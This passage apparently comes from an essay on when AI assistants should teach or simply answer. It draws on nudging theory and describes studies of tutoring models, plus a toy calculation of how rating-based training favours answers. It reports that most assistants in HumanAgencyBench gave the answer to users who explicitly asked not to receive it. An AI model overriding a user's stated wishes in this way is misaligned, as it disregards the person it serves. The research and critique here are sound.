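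Defenders of nudging can also dispute the claim that nudges teach people nothing. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept that someone who meets the same nudge every day may form a habit that survives its removal. But a driver can have a habit of braking early in one car without knowing why it's necessary, and the habit might not carry over to a heavier car that needs 70 metres to stop.

### When people would rather not learn

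Forcing a lesson on someone can be paternalistic too. Sunstein (2017), in *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, makes this argument about institutions that require people to choose for themselves. Opponents of paternalism usually say that people know their own interests best, or that they are entitled to make their own decisions even if they choose badly. Both reasons also apply to someone who decides to leave a choice to an expert because they are busy, bored by the subject, or afraid of making a mistake. Overruling that decision for the person's own good is therefore paternalistic.

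The same argument applies to a user who wants an answer without a lesson. One objection is that such users may be short-sighted, because they feel the effort of learning now and underestimate how much it would help them later. Sunstein accepts that this can happen but sees no general reason to think that people are especially error-prone when they decide to delegate. People tend to be overconfident, so someone who admits that they would choose badly may well be right. Opponents of paternalism would normally respond to short-sightedness by giving people more information, so an assistant could tell the user what they would gain from the lesson and let them decline it.

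In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), Sunstein concludes that whether to make people choose depends largely on the burden of making decisions and the harm done by errors. An assistant's developer may weigh these differently from its users. Hertwig describes a game-theoretic analysis he did with Ryall, in which a policy-maker could permanently remove a bias but nudges instead, in order to exploit the bias later. Removing it would be better for everyone at present. It isn't clear how often real policy-makers do this, but a company that sells automatic braking by subscription would have a similar motive not to teach its drivers about stopping distances.

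Noti and colleagues note that simplification and manipulation have the same mathematical form, so the mathematics of helping people can't be used to detect such a motive. They do think it undesirable for a program to lead a doctor to order costly or invasive tests that are less informative than the alternatives. Hertwig suggests judging whether steering is acceptable by the philosopher John Rawls's principle that officials shouldn't adopt policies they couldn't defend in public. Applied to an assistant, the test is whether users would still accept the help if they knew how it worked and why. Most drivers would probably accept "the car brakes early because you tend to start late". Telling them this also teaches them about their own braking, so steering that is openly explained is partly teaching.

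### Four cases

In an emergency, such as when a lorry has stopped 40 metres ahead, the driver's goal is obvious and there is no time for a lesson. The car should brake, even if that means overriding the driver, which goes further than a nudge. It can teach the driver about stopping distances afterwards, when the near miss is likely to have made them interested. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest that people are most motivated to learn a skill when they have just felt the need for it.

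If a two-hour lesson on filling in a yearly tax form saves ten minutes each year, the user needs 12 years to recover the time, even if they forget nothing in between. Most people would sensibly let a program fill in the form. But a user who thinks that entering a higher tax band raises the tax on all their income might turn down a pay rise months before they next open the program. The program should explain that the higher rate applies only to income above the threshold, because the mistake affects decisions that the program can't help with. It should also flag its assumptions, since a default that suits the average taxpayer may be wrong for someone with unusual income.

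A trainee surgeon has agreed to learn to operate without help, but the patient hasn't necessarily agreed to bear the trainee's mistakes. The AI assistant should therefore prevent harmful errors during an operation and let the trainee struggle on a simulator. A tired trainee may still ask for the answer during practice. Hertwig's idea of *self-nudging*, in which people arrange their own surroundings to resist temptation, suggests that the trainee could tell the assistant in advance to withhold answers. If the assistant later refuses, it is then following the trainee's own decision.

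Sunstein's argument is strongest when a user has asked only for the answer. The assistant should normally answer, and it can offer an explanation that the user is free to ignore. The exception is a question that contains a dangerous mistake. If a cook asks how many minutes to microwave a raw egg, the assistant shouldn't give a number, and explaining in a sentence that pressure builds inside the shell imposes little on the user.

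In these cases, the right kind of help depends on what the person wants, how often they will need the skill and who else bears the risk. An assistant that always gives the answer or always teaches will be wrong in some cases.

### How language models decide when to help

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models leave learners enough room to think. A small language model played the student and wrote out its reasoning on 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. Another model, the teacher, read this reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher could wait or send one message, and the student then continued from that point. The four teachers included OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

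The teachers stepped in on 90% of problems, after reading an average of only 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems that the student had solved on its own. When the teachers could read the whole attempt and knew whether the answer was right, they stepped in on only 54% of problems, and on fewer than 3% of those the student had solved. The teachers evidently could leave a successful student alone, but when they didn't know how an attempt would end, they usually stepped in before it was finished.

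Teo and colleagues also asked 50 people to teach the same student on 30 of the brain teasers. Half of the people saw the reasoning piece by piece, as the models in the table did.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Average point at which they did so | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Stepped in when the student would have succeeded | 37% | 72% |
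| Messages that revealed the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Messages that came close to the solution | 29.7% | 45.1% |

The student would have solved only six of these 30 puzzles alone, so stepping in often was not a mistake in itself. The timing and content of the messages are better evidence of overhelping. People sometimes told the student it was on the right track, which the models never did. Teachers could send only one message, which may have encouraged them to put a lot into it, but people faced the same limit.

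The models' help turned the student's wrong answer into a right one in 25.5% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 5.4%. It made no reliable difference when the student then tried a new problem that required the same skill. This is weak evidence against the teaching, because the student may have been bad at learning from examples. It also gained nothing from seeing its own earlier attempt and whether it was correct. The student was also a language model, which doesn't get frustrated, lose interest or feel proud of solving a puzzle, so the study is a better guide to how these teachers behave than to what people would learn from them.

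### When users ask for a lesson

One of the six parts of *HumanAgencyBench*, by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), tests how assistants respond to users who say they want to learn. In it, 500 simulated users ask a question and request guidance without a direct answer. For example, a student might ask why a statistical measure keeps falling and add that they don't want to be given the explanation. Another language model marks each reply out of ten and deducts seven points for giving the answer.

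The 25 assistants scored 33.5% on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 62.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 42.9%. The typical reply went through the problem in detail and then stated the answer. Respect for the user's wishes can't justify this, because the user had asked for the opposite.

The scores depend on a debatable idea of good teaching. The marking scheme deducts four points from any reply that doesn't ask guiding questions, although a clear hint can be as useful as a question. Two of the judge models also agreed less on this part of the benchmark than on any other. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

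Evidence from real conversations is somewhat more hopeful. In *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 128,569 public conversations about coding and writing. They found signs that users were thinking about the material, such as applying an answer or asking a follow-up question, in 31.9% of users' messages. Only 4.9% of messages showed what they call constructive engagement, in which users test, revise or extend an idea. Constructive engagement was more common in coding, where a failed program gives people something to investigate, than in writing, where they can accept a draft without explaining why.

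In Chen and colleagues' study, about 32% of the assistants' messages gave hints, feedback, explanations or other support for the user's own work. Users were more likely to engage constructively in conversations that contained such support. Feedback and explanations were most strongly linked to engagement, while questions from the assistant had a weak or negative link. But engaged users also prompt more such support, so the support may not have caused the engagement. The researchers didn't test what users learned.

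### Why training may favour answers

Developers often train assistants on people's ratings of their replies. If people rate a reply as soon as they read it, the rating reflects the effort of a lesson but few of its later benefits. Under the earlier rule, this is close to training an assistant with a patience of zero, which would never give a lesson that makes things worse today.

Training can also turn a modest preference into a nearly universal habit. Suppose 70% of people prefer a reply with the answer to one with a hint. A standard method sets the difference between the two replies' rewards to log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training then multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is its reward and β limits how far the assistant can depart from its original behavior. If the assistant first gave answers and hints equally often and β is 0.2, it ends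 up giving answers about 99% of the time. The 30% who preferred a hint will rarely get one unless the assistant can tell which users they are.

Nobody has shown that this accounts for the benchmark results. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that training models to answer questions may explain the low scores for encouraging learning. But they also found large differences between developers, and no consistent link between support for users' agency and training to follow instructions.

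An alternative is to reward the assistant for what users can do later:

reward = immediate approval + λ × later unassisted success.

If an answer scores 0.8 for approval and 0.5 for later success, while a hint scores 0.6 and 0.7, the assistant should give the hint when λ, the weight on later success relative to approval, is above 1. Later success is hard to measure because most users never take a test. Chen and colleagues propose making users' mental engagement, which is easier to measure, an explicit objective. But an assistant could raise engagement by being unhelpful, since users have to think harder when they can't get an answer.

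Teo and colleagues mention a 2025 project by Ellis and colleagues that trains assistants to maximize their users' *empowerment*. In the technical sense that Sturgeon and colleagues describe, empowerment measures how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. It doesn't quite measure understanding, which is what a teacher wants to increase. A driver with good brakes has a lot of control over where the car stops, even if the driver is wrong about the distance. Tian and colleagues' robot had a goal closer to a teacher's, because its reward directly penalized the gap between the person's belief and the truth. But a robot's drift is much easier to specify than everything a chatbot's user might misunderstand.

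### Mixed policies

An assistant can also change its approach during a conversation. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) tested what tutors do when chemistry students get stuck by replaying 150 such moments to the same kind of AI with different instructions. With no special instructions, it gave the answer 50.7% of the time. When told not to give direct answers, it asked another question every time. A tutor with detailed teaching instructions varied its response.

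Always asking another question isn't a good policy either. In 1,260 real sessions with the third tutor, each further message a student stayed stuck lowered the odds of recovering at the next one by 12.7%. At that rate, a 50% chance of recovering would fall to about 34% after five more messages. When one of the tutor's scripted questions failed, students recovered 28.1% of the time if the tutor repeated it and 39.8% if it addressed their mistake instead. The tutor's choices weren't random, so the students who got repeated questions may have differed in other ways. Still, Ahtisham and colleagues reasonably recommend starting with questions, then explaining the specific error, and finally working through a step if the student needs it.

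This policy assumes that the user wants to learn. According to Sturgeon and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have both launched assistants for education, and someone who picks one has at least indicated a preference for learning. But someone still has to decide how the ordinary assistant behaves by default. Many people keep the default, and, as with the cafeteria, no default is neutral.

The assistant could infer what the user wants. Chen and colleagues found that 32% of conversations included an explicit sign that the user wanted to learn. In the rest, the assistant can guess or ask. Suppose an unwanted hint carries a penalty of 1, because the user has to ask again, an unwanted answer carries a penalty of 4, because the user can no longer work it out alone, and asking what the user wants carries a penalty of 0.5. To minimize the expected penalty, the assistant should give the answer if the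 chance that the user wants to learn is below 12.5%, give a hint if it is above 50%, and ask in between. If the assistant remembers the reply, it can ask once for many tasks, which lowers the penalty per task.

In *HumanAgencyBench*, assistants scored 24.2% on average for asking about missing information, but the four newest models scored between 62% and 81%. Those tests concerned the details of a task. Asking whether someone wants teaching or steering is more awkward, because the question can reveal the mistake. If a car asks "Shall I work around your belief that you need only 30 metres?", it casts doubt on that belief. It has to ask beforehand and in general terms, for example whether it should brake, explain or do both when it expects the driver to brake too late. The driver can answer that without knowing of any mistake, and can change the setting later.
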